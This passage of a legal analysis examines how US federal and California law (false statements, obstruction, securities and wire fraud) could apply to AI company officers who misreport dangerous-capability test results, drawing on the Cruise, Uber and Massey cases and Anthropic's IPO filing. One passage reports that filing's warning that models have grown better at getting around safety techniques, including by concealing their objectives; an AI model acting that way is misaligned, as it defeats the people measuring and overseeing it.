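The Congressional Research Service cites two decisions that limit how the law applies to statements made to private companies. In *Lowe v. United States* (1944), an appeals court held that lying to a company about its work under a federal contract did not fall within federal jurisdiction. Another court followed *Lowe* in *United States v. Blankenship* (2004), calling it "good law". These cases would help a developer accused of lying to a business customer that held a federal contract, but they have little bearing on lies to a state government.

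Ninth Circuit case law is more useful to a California developer. *United States v. Facchini* (1989) involved false unemployment claims submitted to an Oregon state agency. The full court required a direct relationship between the false statement and an authorised function of a federal agency, and found that the Oregon claims lacked one.

Filings under SB 53 have no obvious relationship of that kind. California wrote the reporting rules, its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and no federal agency runs or funds the scheme. The office does receive federal disaster grants, and a prosecutor could cite a 2011 appeals decision saying that jurisdiction "may exist" when a state agency receives federal support. But disaster grants do not pay for the AI reports. If any federal grant were enough, almost every lie to a state government would be a federal crime, since most state agencies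 receive federal money.

SB 53 also lets the office pass incident reports to the federal government. That is a slightly better argument for applying Section 1001, because *Yermian* shows that a person can violate it with a document first given to someone else. But the Defense Department needed Yermian's form to decide on his security clearance, whereas federal officials may never ask for a developer's incident report.

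A federal link could arise in other ways. In *United States v. Rahman* (2015), an appeals court found federal jurisdiction over false statements to a state deputy fire marshal because state and federal officials were investigating the fire together. If the FTC and California jointly investigated an AI company, lying to the state's investigator could be a federal crime by the same reasoning. Congress could also create the link by funding the state schemes or making a federal agency responsible for them.

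Even with a plausible federal link, prosecutors would have to be willing to bring the case. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the White House has issued executive orders to halt state AI regulation, so the Justice Department might be reluctant to argue that a state's AI filings are a federal matter.

The officer in the test case has therefore probably not violated Section 1001 if the false sentence goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state felony of offering a false instrument remains the more likely charge. If SB 1047's June draft had become law, the officer could have faced a perjury charge in California without any federal link. If the officer also sends the sentence to CAISI, federal prosecutors can charge that lie, but they would need a separate federal link to charge the copy sent to the state.

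## Obstructing an investigation or falsifying its records

An officer who lies to protect a company from an investigation may be guilty of obstruction as well as of making a false statement. Federal law has several obstruction offences, which differ mainly in whether an investigation or proceeding must already be under way when the person acts. None requires an oath, and two carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with five under Section 1001.

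### The federal offences

| Offence | What must exist when the person acts | What the person must do | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1505 | A pending federal agency proceeding or congressional inquiry that the person knows about | Corruptly obstruct it, or try to | Five years, or eight if terrorism is involved |
| Section 1512(c) | An official proceeding, which the person may only foresee | Destroy, alter or hide evidence, or otherwise impair it | 20 years |
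| Section 1519 | A federal matter, which the person may only contemplate | Destroy, alter, hide or falsify a record, intending to obstruct or influence the matter | 20 years |

Section 1505 has the strictest timing requirement because the proceeding or congressional inquiry must already be under way. Courts usually treat an agency's formal investigation as a proceeding if the agency can issue subpoenas or take sworn testimony, so the FTC's inquiry into AI companies probably qualifies. A letter from a senator acting without a committee probably does not.

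Section 1505 covers more kinds of deceit. In 1991 a federal appeals court reversed the Section 1505 convictions of John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, because it found the word "corruptly" too vague to cover lying to Congress. Congress responded in 1996 by defining the word to include making a "false or misleading statement" and withholding information. Reporting an accurate 10% score from a weakened test might therefore support a charge under Section 1505, even though it would be hard to prosecute as a false statement after *Thompson*.

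Congress passed Section 1519 in 2002 in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. It applies to anyone who knowingly falsifies, hides or destroys a record with intent to obstruct or influence "the investigation or proper administration of any matter" within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so the agency need not have opened an investigation.

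The facts of the Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) show how little the crime requires. Ahmad Abouammo had worked at Twitter and sold a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents for $300,000. Two FBI agents visited his home in Seattle and asked for documents to support his claim that the money was for consulting. He went upstairs, created a fake invoice and emailed it to one of them while they waited. The forgery was discovered from the file's metadata.

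The justices unanimously held that prosecutors should not have tried him in San Francisco, because the only act that Section 1519 prohibits in a case like his is falsifying the document, which he did in Seattle. Justice Kagan explained that the crime is complete once someone falsifies a document with the required intent, even if they never use it. The falsehood does not have to affect the investigation. The section's text also does not require the falsehood to be material, so an officer could not defend changing 15% to 12% by arguing that it made no difference to anyone. However, a trivial change would make it harder to prove an intent to obstruct.

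Section 1512(c) was once the broadest of the three. Its first part covers destroying, altering or hiding evidence, and its second covers anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Prosecutors used the second part against people who entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court voted six to three to narrow that part. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the integrity or availability of something used in the proceeding, such as a record or a witness's testimony.

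*Fischer* makes little difference to lies about AI safety. Chief Justice John Roberts gave creating false evidence as an example of conduct that the second part of Section 1512(c) still covers, and a fabricated test result would fit that example. An executive who delayed an FTC hearing by pressing officials to cancel it would be harder to charge under Section 1512(c).

The Ninth Circuit had already limited the section in another way, holding in *United States v. Ermoian* (2013) that an FBI criminal investigation is not an "official proceeding". A fake record given to FBI agents in California would therefore be easier to prosecute under Section 1519.

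AI companies generate huge volumes of test transcripts, and routinely deleting them is not obstruction in itself. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents as investigators approached, and a jury convicted it under another part of Section 1512. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, partly because the jury instructions allowed a conviction even if the firm had no particular official proceeding in mind. The justices also said that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid document retention policy. A manager who orders staff to apply a neglected deletion policy the day after an FTC demand arrives would have trouble relying on that statement.

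### California's evidence offences

California has its own laws against tampering with evidence in inquiries that state law authorises. Section 134 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to prepare a false or backdated record intending it to be produced as genuine, for a deceitful purpose, in a trial, proceeding or inquiry. As with Section 1519, a person can be guilty even if nobody uses the record.

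Section 132 makes it a felony to offer a written document in evidence knowing that it is forged, fraudulently altered or backdated. This does not cover every false document. A company's letter that falsely describes a trial is not forged, because the company really wrote it, but a results table in which someone has changed 40% to 20% is fraudulently altered. Both felonies carry up to three years.

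Destroying evidence is a much less serious offence under California law than under federal law. Deleting a trial result to defeat a federal investigation could bring 20 years in prison. California's Section 135 makes it a misdemeanour, with a maximum of six months in jail, to destroy or hide a record knowing that it is about to be produced in evidence.

### The Cruise crash report

The nearest precedent for an AI company is the case of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The vehicle did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

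The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report such crashes within one day and to send an update on the tenth day. On its form, NHTSA asks for a written description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to its *Consent Order*.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees spoke to NHTSA by videoconference the next morning and described the accident without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. Cruise filed its one-day report that afternoon, and the narrative left out the dragging.

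Cruise had already sent NHTSA the full video earlier that day, before filing the report. But the company did not correct the narrative, and its next report, on 11 October, also left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, a month after the crash.

A law firm that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hired to review the episode found that it involved both accident and choice. Liedtke (2024) reported in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation into the gruesome Cruise robotaxi* that Cruise at first believed California regulators had seen the whole video, but later learned that streaming problems had cut out the footage of the dragging. The review blamed managers for a "myopic focus" on the company's reputation once they knew this.

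In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. Two months later federal prosecutors charged it with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, which is the language of Section 1519. They resolved the case the same day through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a company admits the conduct and prosecutors suspend the charge while it meets set conditions. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, the usual maximum for a company convicted of one federal felony. It also agreed to cooperate with investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors annually for three years.

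Prosecutors charged only the company, Cruise, and counted in its favour that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Claims Journal reported that the chief executive and his co-founder had resigned, and that Cruise had fired nine executives, including its chief legal and policy officer. None of them appears to have been prosecuted over the report.

General Motors shut down Cruise in December 2024, weeks after the agreement was announced, according to Fortune's *Cruise LLC* page. The agreement's three-year term still runs until November 2027, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement before then. They do not appear to have done so.

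The criminal fine was a small part of the consequences. California revoked Cruise's permit, and the company temporarily stopped all operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Claims Journal put General Motors' settlement with the injured woman at $8 million or more.

### Omissions when the regulator prescribes the contents

The U.S. Attorney's Office treated Cruise's report as false even though each sentence in its narrative may have been true. The form required post-crash details, and leaving out the dragging made the report "inaccurate and incomplete". As in Justice Alito's cookie example, a partial answer to a specific question can be false.

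The Cruise agreement is weaker authority than a court ruling because the company admitted the charge, so no judge decided whether an omission can falsify a record. The agreement also came four months before *Thompson*. A defendant at trial would argue that true sentences cannot falsify anything. Prosecutors could point to the form, and to the words "conceals" and "covers up" in Section 1519, which do not require a false sentence.

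The video would also have mattered more at trial. A company that hands over a recording of what its report omits can readily argue that it did not intend to hide it. A prosecutor would answer that busy officials rely on summaries, and that Cruise had a second chance to correct the narrative and didn't take it. The agreement suggests that giving an agency the raw evidence is not a safe substitute for an accurate report. An AI developer that sent the government thousands of pages of test transcripts with a summary that omitted the worst run would be in a similar position.

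SB 53 requires only a short and plain description of a critical safety incident, so a developer that left out an embarrassing detail could argue that the description was still complete for its purpose. Such an omission would be much easier to prove if the form required developers to list every trial run on the model and its result. Section 1519 also applies only to federal matters, so a false SB 53 filing would not normally violate it, however precise California's form became.

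### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

Cruise's managers lost their jobs, but Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was convicted of a felony. In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly posted code and used it to download data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The FTC began investigating the company's data security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, in 2015. He gave a presentation to FTC staff, testified under oath about encryption and supervised some of the company's written statements to the agency.

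In October 2016 hackers breached Uber again in almost the same way and took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) describes what followed. Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement presented the hack as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. Sullivan then approved further statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In 2017 Sullivan told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

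A jury convicted Sullivan under Section 1505 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding, and also of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation but warned that the next such defendant would go to prison, "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) quotes the remark.

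One issue in Sullivan's appeal that matters for an AI company's officers was the "nexus", the link between the conduct and the proceeding. The Supreme Court has required a nexus under other obstruction laws, partly so that a person who lies with no proceeding in mind is not guilty of obstruction. The government conceded during the appeal that Section 1505 requires one too. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, finding that the jury instructions already implied a nexus because there was only one proceeding and Sullivan knew about it.

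Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, so the jury should not have been able to convict him for withholding information. A similar argument had succeeded under Section 1001 in *Safavian*. But Uber did have a duty to disclose, and federal law punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime. The court found that a jury that believed Sullivan had withheld the information to influence the FTC must also have believed he caused Uber to break its duty. It left open whether his own silence, without a personal duty to disclose, could violate Section 1505.

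An officer can therefore be liable even when a legal demand is addressed to the company. Suppose the FTC orders a developer to produce its biological test results, and the officer keeps the 40% result from the lawyers preparing the response. The developer has a duty to produce that result, and the officer has caused its failure to do so.

The Ninth Circuit amended its opinion in November 2025 and declined to rehear the case. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to consider the nexus question. The Court refused on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), so his conviction stands.

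Sullivan's misprision conviction would be harder to repeat in a case about AI. It depended on the hackers having committed a felony that he knew about. If a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers without any employee intending it, there might be no felony for an executive to conceal, although lying to investigators about the break-in could still be obstruction.

### The test case before and after an inquiry opens

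Suppose an employee tells the officer that she has reported the 40% result to the FTC, which has not opened an inquiry. The officer writes a memo stating "Testing found the model below threshold", backdates it to the week of the trial and saves it in the company's files in case anyone asks.

Section 1505 does not apply because no proceeding is pending. Section 1519 probably applies because the officer falsified a record in contemplation of a federal matter. Under *Abouammo*, the crime is complete when the officer saves the memo, even if the FTC never opens an inquiry or sees the memo. A charge under Section 1512(c) is possible but harder to prove, because the prosecutor would need to show that the officer foresaw a particular official proceeding.

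The employee's warning makes the case provable. If the officer had written the same memo only to calm investors, without thinking of any federal agency, it would still be falsified but would not violate Section 1519.

Once the FTC has sent the company a demand and the officer knows about it, all three federal offences can apply. Putting the false sentence in the company's written response would violate Section 1505 and probably Section 1519. Telling an investigator the same thing in conversation would fall under Sections 1505 and 1001, but not Section 1519, which requires a record or object. Changing the figure in the results table would support charges under Sections 1512(c) and 1519, and an evaluator who knowingly made the change on the officer's instructions could face the same charges.

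The false sentence on the company's website is less clearly obstruction, because the officer might have published it to reassure customers. A misleading public statement is not obstruction just because the FTC has issued a demand. The prosecutor would have to show that the officer meant the sentence to influence the inquiry, perhaps with a message saying that FTC staff would read the page.

Section 1519 might cover the copy sent to CAISSI even if no investigation was expected, because it protects the "proper administration" of federal matters as well as investigations. In *Rodgers*, the Supreme Court read similar language about an agency's jurisdiction broadly. If courts accepted this reading of Section 1519, putting the lie in a document would raise the maximum sentence from five years to 20. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the officer meant to influence CAISSI's work. A court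 might also hesitate to apply the law to an ordinary voluntary report, because it was passed to stop evidence tampering.

The copy sent to California's Office of Emergency Services involves no federal matter, and receiving a routine summary is probably not an "inquiry" under Section 134 of the Penal Code. An investigation of the company by the state's Attorney General would count as one. An officer who prepared a false trial record during such an investigation, to show the Attorney General's staff, would commit a felony under Section 134 even before anyone at the state read it.

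## Lying to investors about safety

An AI company that knowingly lies about safety to people buying its shares may be committing securities fraud, which means deceiving people in connection with buying or selling shares or other investments. Securities fraud can carry a longer sentence than perjury, and the lie doesn't have to be made to a government body. But prosecutors have to show why the lie would matter to someone investing to make money.

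### What makes securities fraud a crime

The main federal rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 10b-5, which bans false statements, half-truths and fraudulent schemes connected with the purchase or sale of securities, such as stocks. The SEC and investors can sue over a violation, but they must prove that the defendant meant to deceive or was extremely reckless. A willful violation is also a crime, which the Justice Department must prove beyond reasonable doubt. It doesn't have to prove that any investor relied on the lie or lost money.

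"Willfully" is easier to prove here than under Section 1001. In *United States v. Tarallo* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the defendant had to know that his conduct was wrongful, but not that it was illegal. It also allowed the jury to convict him if he had recklessly disregarded whether his statements were true. An officer who tells investors that a model passed its tests, without caring whether it did, could be guilty of securities fraud. Unusually, the statute bars prison for breaking an SEC rule if the defendant proves that he did not know of the rule.

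Several federal and state laws overlap.

| Law | What it covers | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, through Rule 10b-5 | Deception connected with buying or selling any security | 20 years |
| Section 1348 of Title 18 | Schemes to defraud, and attempts, involving securities of companies that must report to the SEC | 25 years |
| Securities Act | Deception in offering or selling securities, and false or incomplete registration statements | Five years |
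| New York's Martin Act | Intentional deception that obtains more than $250 through the sale of securities | Four years |
| California's Corporations Code | Untrue or misleading statements in offers or sales of securities in the state | Five years |

A company files a registration statement with the SEC before it offers shares to the public. The Securities Act makes it a crime to willfully leave out a material fact that the rules require in the statement, so a pure omission can be prosecuted there, even though it was not enough for the investors' claim in *Macquarie*. SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks of investing in it, and a prosecutor could argue that this description should include a failed test of a major model.

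The state laws require prosecutors to prove less about what the defendant knew than perjury does. New York's Martin Act includes a misdemeanour, punishable by up to 364 days in jail, that does not require an intent to deceive. In *People v. Simon* (1995), the California Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the seller either knew the statement was misleading or was criminally negligent in failing to find out. Criminal negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness, but an officer who honestly believed a false test result could still be guilty of it. New York's Attorney General can also prosecute under the Martin Act without a request from another agency, but generally needs one to prosecute the state's false-filing crimes.

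Except for Section 1348, these laws cover private companies. The Exchange Act expressly includes unlisted securities, such as the shares startups sell to venture capital firms. CaaStle, a clothing-rental technology company, was privately held when its founder defrauded its investors. She pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud in a scheme with hundreds of victims (Perera, 2026, *Fashion Tech Biz CEO Pleads Guilty To $300M Investor Fraud*).

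Lying to an investor may be a crime even if the investor decides not to buy, because the Securities Act and California's law both cover offers.

### When safety matters to an investor

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. For an event that may never happen, the Court said materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how large it would be.

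Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion and think there is a 2% chance that its model will cause a disaster that bankrupts it. Their expected loss from that risk is $2 billion. If a failed safety test would raise their estimate to 4%, a developer that hides the result hides another $2 billion of expected loss. Real investors cannot estimate such a risk this precisely, but the calculation shows why an unlikely disaster can be material.

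Safety also affects profits in more ordinary ways, since a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold may have to pay for more safeguards, delay the release or refuse some customers. Companies have started to tell investors this. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that its business and operating results could suffer if it failed to manage AI safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The filing also describes capabilities that emerge only after release, which could force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A company that has published such warnings would find it hard to argue that investors do not care about safety tests.

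In the test case, a defence lawyer could still argue that some investors might pay more for a model that takes novices through 40% of a laboratory protocol than for one that takes them through 20%, because it is more capable. The prosecutor would have to show that the cost of the safeguards, or the risk of lawsuits and regulation, outweighed the appeal of the extra capability or was at least important to a buyer.

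### Slogans and specific claims

Courts treat some corporate statements as "puffery", meaning they are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had told them it had policies for complying with the law. Its share price had fallen after the federal government found serious failures in its Medicare business. An appeals court ruled against the shareholders because the insurer's statements were generic.

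Arena Pharmaceuticals made a more specific claim, telling investors that animal studies supported the safety of its weight-loss drug. It did not tell them that rats in one study had developed tumours and that regulators were asking about them. In *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let the investors' suit proceed, because a company that cites its animal studies as support has to disclose the bad one too. An AI developer that tells investors its biological evaluations are reassuring, but leaves out a trial with worrying results, would be in much the same position. Both cases were civil, but prosecutors have to prove materiality under the same standard.

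AI executives often mix slogans with statements of intent. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Neither statement includes a number or date that investors could check. A court would probably treat the second as a slogan, and the first could be false only if Amodei did not mean it when he said it. A promise to release no model until a named trial gave a result below 25% would be easier to enforce, so companies have a reason not to make one.

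### The trial of Don Blankenship

The closest precedent for prosecuting an executive over safety claims to investors comes from coal mining. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had cited the mine for hundreds of safety violations in the two years before. Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, received production reports from the mine every half hour.

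Massey's share price fell after the explosion. Within days the company issued a statement, also filed with the SEC, saying that it did not condone violations of mine safety rules and strove to comply with them at all times. Prosecutors said Blankenship knew this was false. They charged him with securities fraud, making false statements to the SEC under Section 1001, and conspiracy. Together the charges carried up to 30 years in prison.

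At the trial in 2015, jurors heard calls that Blankenship had recorded himself. They also saw a message telling managers to produce coal and deal with ventilation later. The defence called no witnesses. On 3 December the jury acquitted him of securities fraud and of the false-statement charge. It convicted him only of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour. The judge gave him the maximum of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. (*United States v. Blankenship* (2004), the decision on lies to private contractors cited earlier, involved a different defendant.)

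Juries do not explain their verdicts, but the wording of the statement probably made the felony charges harder to prove. A company can strive to follow a rule and still break it hundreds of times, so prosecutors had to prove that Massey was not trying to comply or that its chief executive approved of the violations. They also had to prove that he knew the statement was false.

The safety charge depended on what people at the mine did, so jurors could look at staffing, ventilation and production orders without interpreting a press statement. The appeals court also confirmed that reckless disregard of whether the mine was breaking the standards was enough for a conviction.

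Massey's investors did better in a civil suit. They complained about the same kind of assurances but also alleged that the company had published accident rates that were too low. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled for $265 million.

Prosecutors of an AI executive would lack the charge that succeeded against Blankenship. Congress made it a crime to willfully violate mandatory mine safety standards, but no equivalent federal standards exist for frontier models, and SB 53 imposes only civil penalties on a developer that ignores its own framework. If a jury acquitted an AI executive of lying to investors, there might be no safety offence left to convict them of. But a statement like "Testing found the model below threshold" would be much easier to prove false than a claim to be striving.

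### Prosecutions over claims about AI

Prosecutors have charged several founders with deceiving investors about AI products. Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose app was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that he had raised more than $40 million from venture capital firms, and that prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. They alleged that overseas contract workers had processed the purchases by hand. The workers were in the Philippines and Romania, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). No verdict appears to have been reported since.

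In June 2024 prosecutors brought the same two charges against Ilit Raz, who founded the recruitment startup Joonko. The company said it used AI to find job candidates from underrepresented groups, and raised at least $21 million. The alleged lies were mainly about the business and included invented customers and forged bank statements. No plea or verdict in that case has been widely reported either.

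Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising technology company Kubient, did go to prison. Kubient sold an AI tool for detecting fake traffic to online advertisements. Around the time of its first public share sale in 2020, it recorded $1.3 million in revenue for testing that it had not done, and Roberts had staff produce false reports of the tool's results. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024 and was sentenced to a year and a day. Of these cases, Kubient's is the most like the test case, because it involved fabricated test results.

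One of the 2026 startup fraud convictions, none of which involved AI, shows how prosecutors can prove what a founder knew. In August a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman, the founder of a cryptocurrency company, of falsely telling investors that its automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. In an AI case, a member of an evaluation team could testify about what the founder knew.

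Prosecutors can also charge lies to investors as wire fraud, without using securities law. Joseph Sanberg, co-founder of the finance company Aspiration, showed investors documents listing $250 million in available cash when the company had less than $1 million. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and the Department of Justice (2026) put his victims' losses at $248 million or more.

In all these cases, investors paid for something that did not exist or did not work. None of the founders was accused of hiding that a product was dangerous. The legal elements are the same for both kinds of lie, but a jury can easily see why an investor would object to an automated app that was really run by people. It is harder to explain how a working model that is dangerously good at biology harms an investor.

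### The Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It published the filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

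OpenAI has no public prospectus. It ruled out a 2026 share offering, citing safety (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). Altman said the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Section 1348 therefore now covers lies to buyers of Anthropic's shares but probably not lies to OpenAI's private investors, whom the Exchange Act, the Securities Act and state law still protect.

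Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

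Readers disagree about how candid this is. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That is a criticism of emphasis, and a mild tone is not securities fraud unless it makes a particular statement misleading. A prosecutor would have to identify that statement.

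The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged the document's accuracy, and that "any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense". This standard warning is easy to misread, but it refers to claiming the SEC's endorsement. The general securities laws cover lies elsewhere in the document.

Listing risks does not protect a company that describes a past event as a possibility. Facebook warned investors in 2016 that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Ninth Circuit let investors' suit over that warning proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it. By the same reasoning, a developer tells a half-truth if it writes "our models may reach dangerous capability thresholds"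 when a test has already shown that one has.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 34% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times. Buyers had already allowed for the general danger of advanced AI when they decided what to pay, but they could not have allowed for a particular failed test if the company had hidden it. A defence lawyer in a future case would therefore be wrong to argue that investors who had read about human extinction and bought anyway would not have cared about one more test result.

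### Investors' money and the public's safety

Securities law was written to protect people's investments, and Anthropic's IPO prospectus reflects that purpose. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms such as the loss of skills among workers who rely on AI.

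The test for materiality has the same limit. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so a disaster that kills a hundred people and one that kills a hundred thousand are equally material if either would bankrupt the company. A developer can also deceive the public while telling its investors the truth. A private developer could show its venture backers the 40% result under a confidentiality agreement and publish "below threshold" on its website. Those backers would have no claim, though anyone else who bought shares because of the website might.

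The best reply is that the law punishes lying to investors, whatever Congress's purpose in passing it. An officer who deceives investors about a dangerous model can go to prison even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047's large civil penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat. The reply is stronger for listed companies, because an SEC rule generally stops them from giving important information to favoured investors before everyone else. The public therefore sees the same statements as the market.

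A listed company must also keep filing reports. Its officers certify the financial reports under a separate criminal law, and a false claim about safety in those reports could be securities fraud.

But investors are a poor substitute for a regulator. They may know that a model is dangerous and buy the shares anyway because it is profitable, and securities law allows that. They may also have little power over the company. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders who disliked a safety decision could sell their shares but could not overrule it. Investors therefore can't be relied on to stop a company that is dangerous but honest. The perjury clause would not have stopped such a company either, because it also punished only lying, though it would have required an officer to tell the state what investors knew.

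### The test case

If the investors in the test case buy shares after reading "Testing found the model below threshold", the officer has probably committed securities fraud under the Exchange Act, whether the company is private or listed. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 25 under Section 1348 if the company is listed. If nobody buys, prosecutors could still use the Securities Act, because the officer lied while offering the shares.

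The main dispute would be over materiality. To prove it, the prosecutor could show how much the extra safeguards would have cost and how long they would have delayed the release. An internal message in which someone at the company worried about the share price would help prove both materiality and intent.

Whether a false safety statement on a company's website can be securities fraud depends on who was expected to read it. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a mining company had issued a press release playing down a large ore discovery. An appeals court held that a public statement is connected with share trading if it is made in a way reasonably likely to influence investors. Statements on a listed AI developer's website could meet that test, since traders follow its safety reports. An officer would have a better defence if the company were private and had no shares on offer, or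 if the officer had only customers in mind.

The confidential copy that a company sends to California's Office of Emergency Services normally has no connection with share sales, but it would if the company showed the filing to investors as proof that its model was safe.

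## Wire fraud, and conspiracy to deceive a regulator

Wire fraud is the main federal crime protecting a business customer who pays for a model after being falsely told "Testing found the model below threshold." It is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception that uses electronic communication. It requires no oath, an ordinary email is enough, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. It doesn't cover many lies to regulators, because the liar has to be after someone's money or property.

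### What counts as money or property

Carl Cleveland, a New Orleans lawyer, helped a family apply for a Louisiana licence to run video poker machines at a truck stop. The application named the two adult children as the only owners. Prosecutors alleged that Cleveland and the children's father were the real owners, and had hidden this because their own tax and financial problems might have kept them from getting the licence. A jury convicted Cleveland of mail fraud, an older crime than wire fraud that covers schemes using the post. Courts interpret the two laws the same way.

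Justice Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), rejected the mail fraud charge. A licence may be valuable to the business that holds it, but mail fraud requires that the thing obtained be property in the victim's hands. Before Louisiana issued the licence, it had only a power to regulate. The state had not lost money either, because the business had paid it its full share of revenue, more than $1.2 million. Ginsburg also objected that the government's reading would let federal prosecutors police lies in a huge number of state and local filings. Louisiana already made it a crime to lie on a video poker application.

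Prosecutors could still argue that a lie costs a public body money if it makes staff do unnecessary work, but *Kelly v. United States* (2020) weakened that argument. Aides to New Jersey's governor cut a town's access to the George Washington Bridge to a single lane to punish its mayor for refusing to endorse the governor. They claimed the change was for a traffic study, and the bridge's operator had to pay engineers and toll collectors for the sham study.

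The justices unanimously reversed the aides' convictions. They held that reallocating the lanes was regulation and that the wages were only an "incidental byproduct" of the scheme. Stein (2021), a lawyer writing in *Business Crimes Bulletin*, points out that this rule applies even if the defendant foresaw the cost. Public employees' labour can still count as property when the defendant is trying to obtain it, for example when a mayor gets city workers to renovate his daughter's house.

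In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected another theory of wire fraud, in the case of Louis Ciminelli. His construction company paid a lobbyist and helped write the bidding requirements for state-funded projects in Buffalo, which it then won, including one worth $750 million. Prosecutors argued that deceiving the body that awarded the contracts had deprived it of information it needed to decide how to spend its money, and so of its "right to control" its assets. The Court held that such information is not a traditional form of property, and noted that under the government's theory almost any deceptive act could be a federal crime.

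After *Ciminelli*, prosecutors can convict the officer in the test case of wire fraud only if they prove that the officer hid the 40% result to get a customer's money. Proving that the customer never learned about the result isn't enough.

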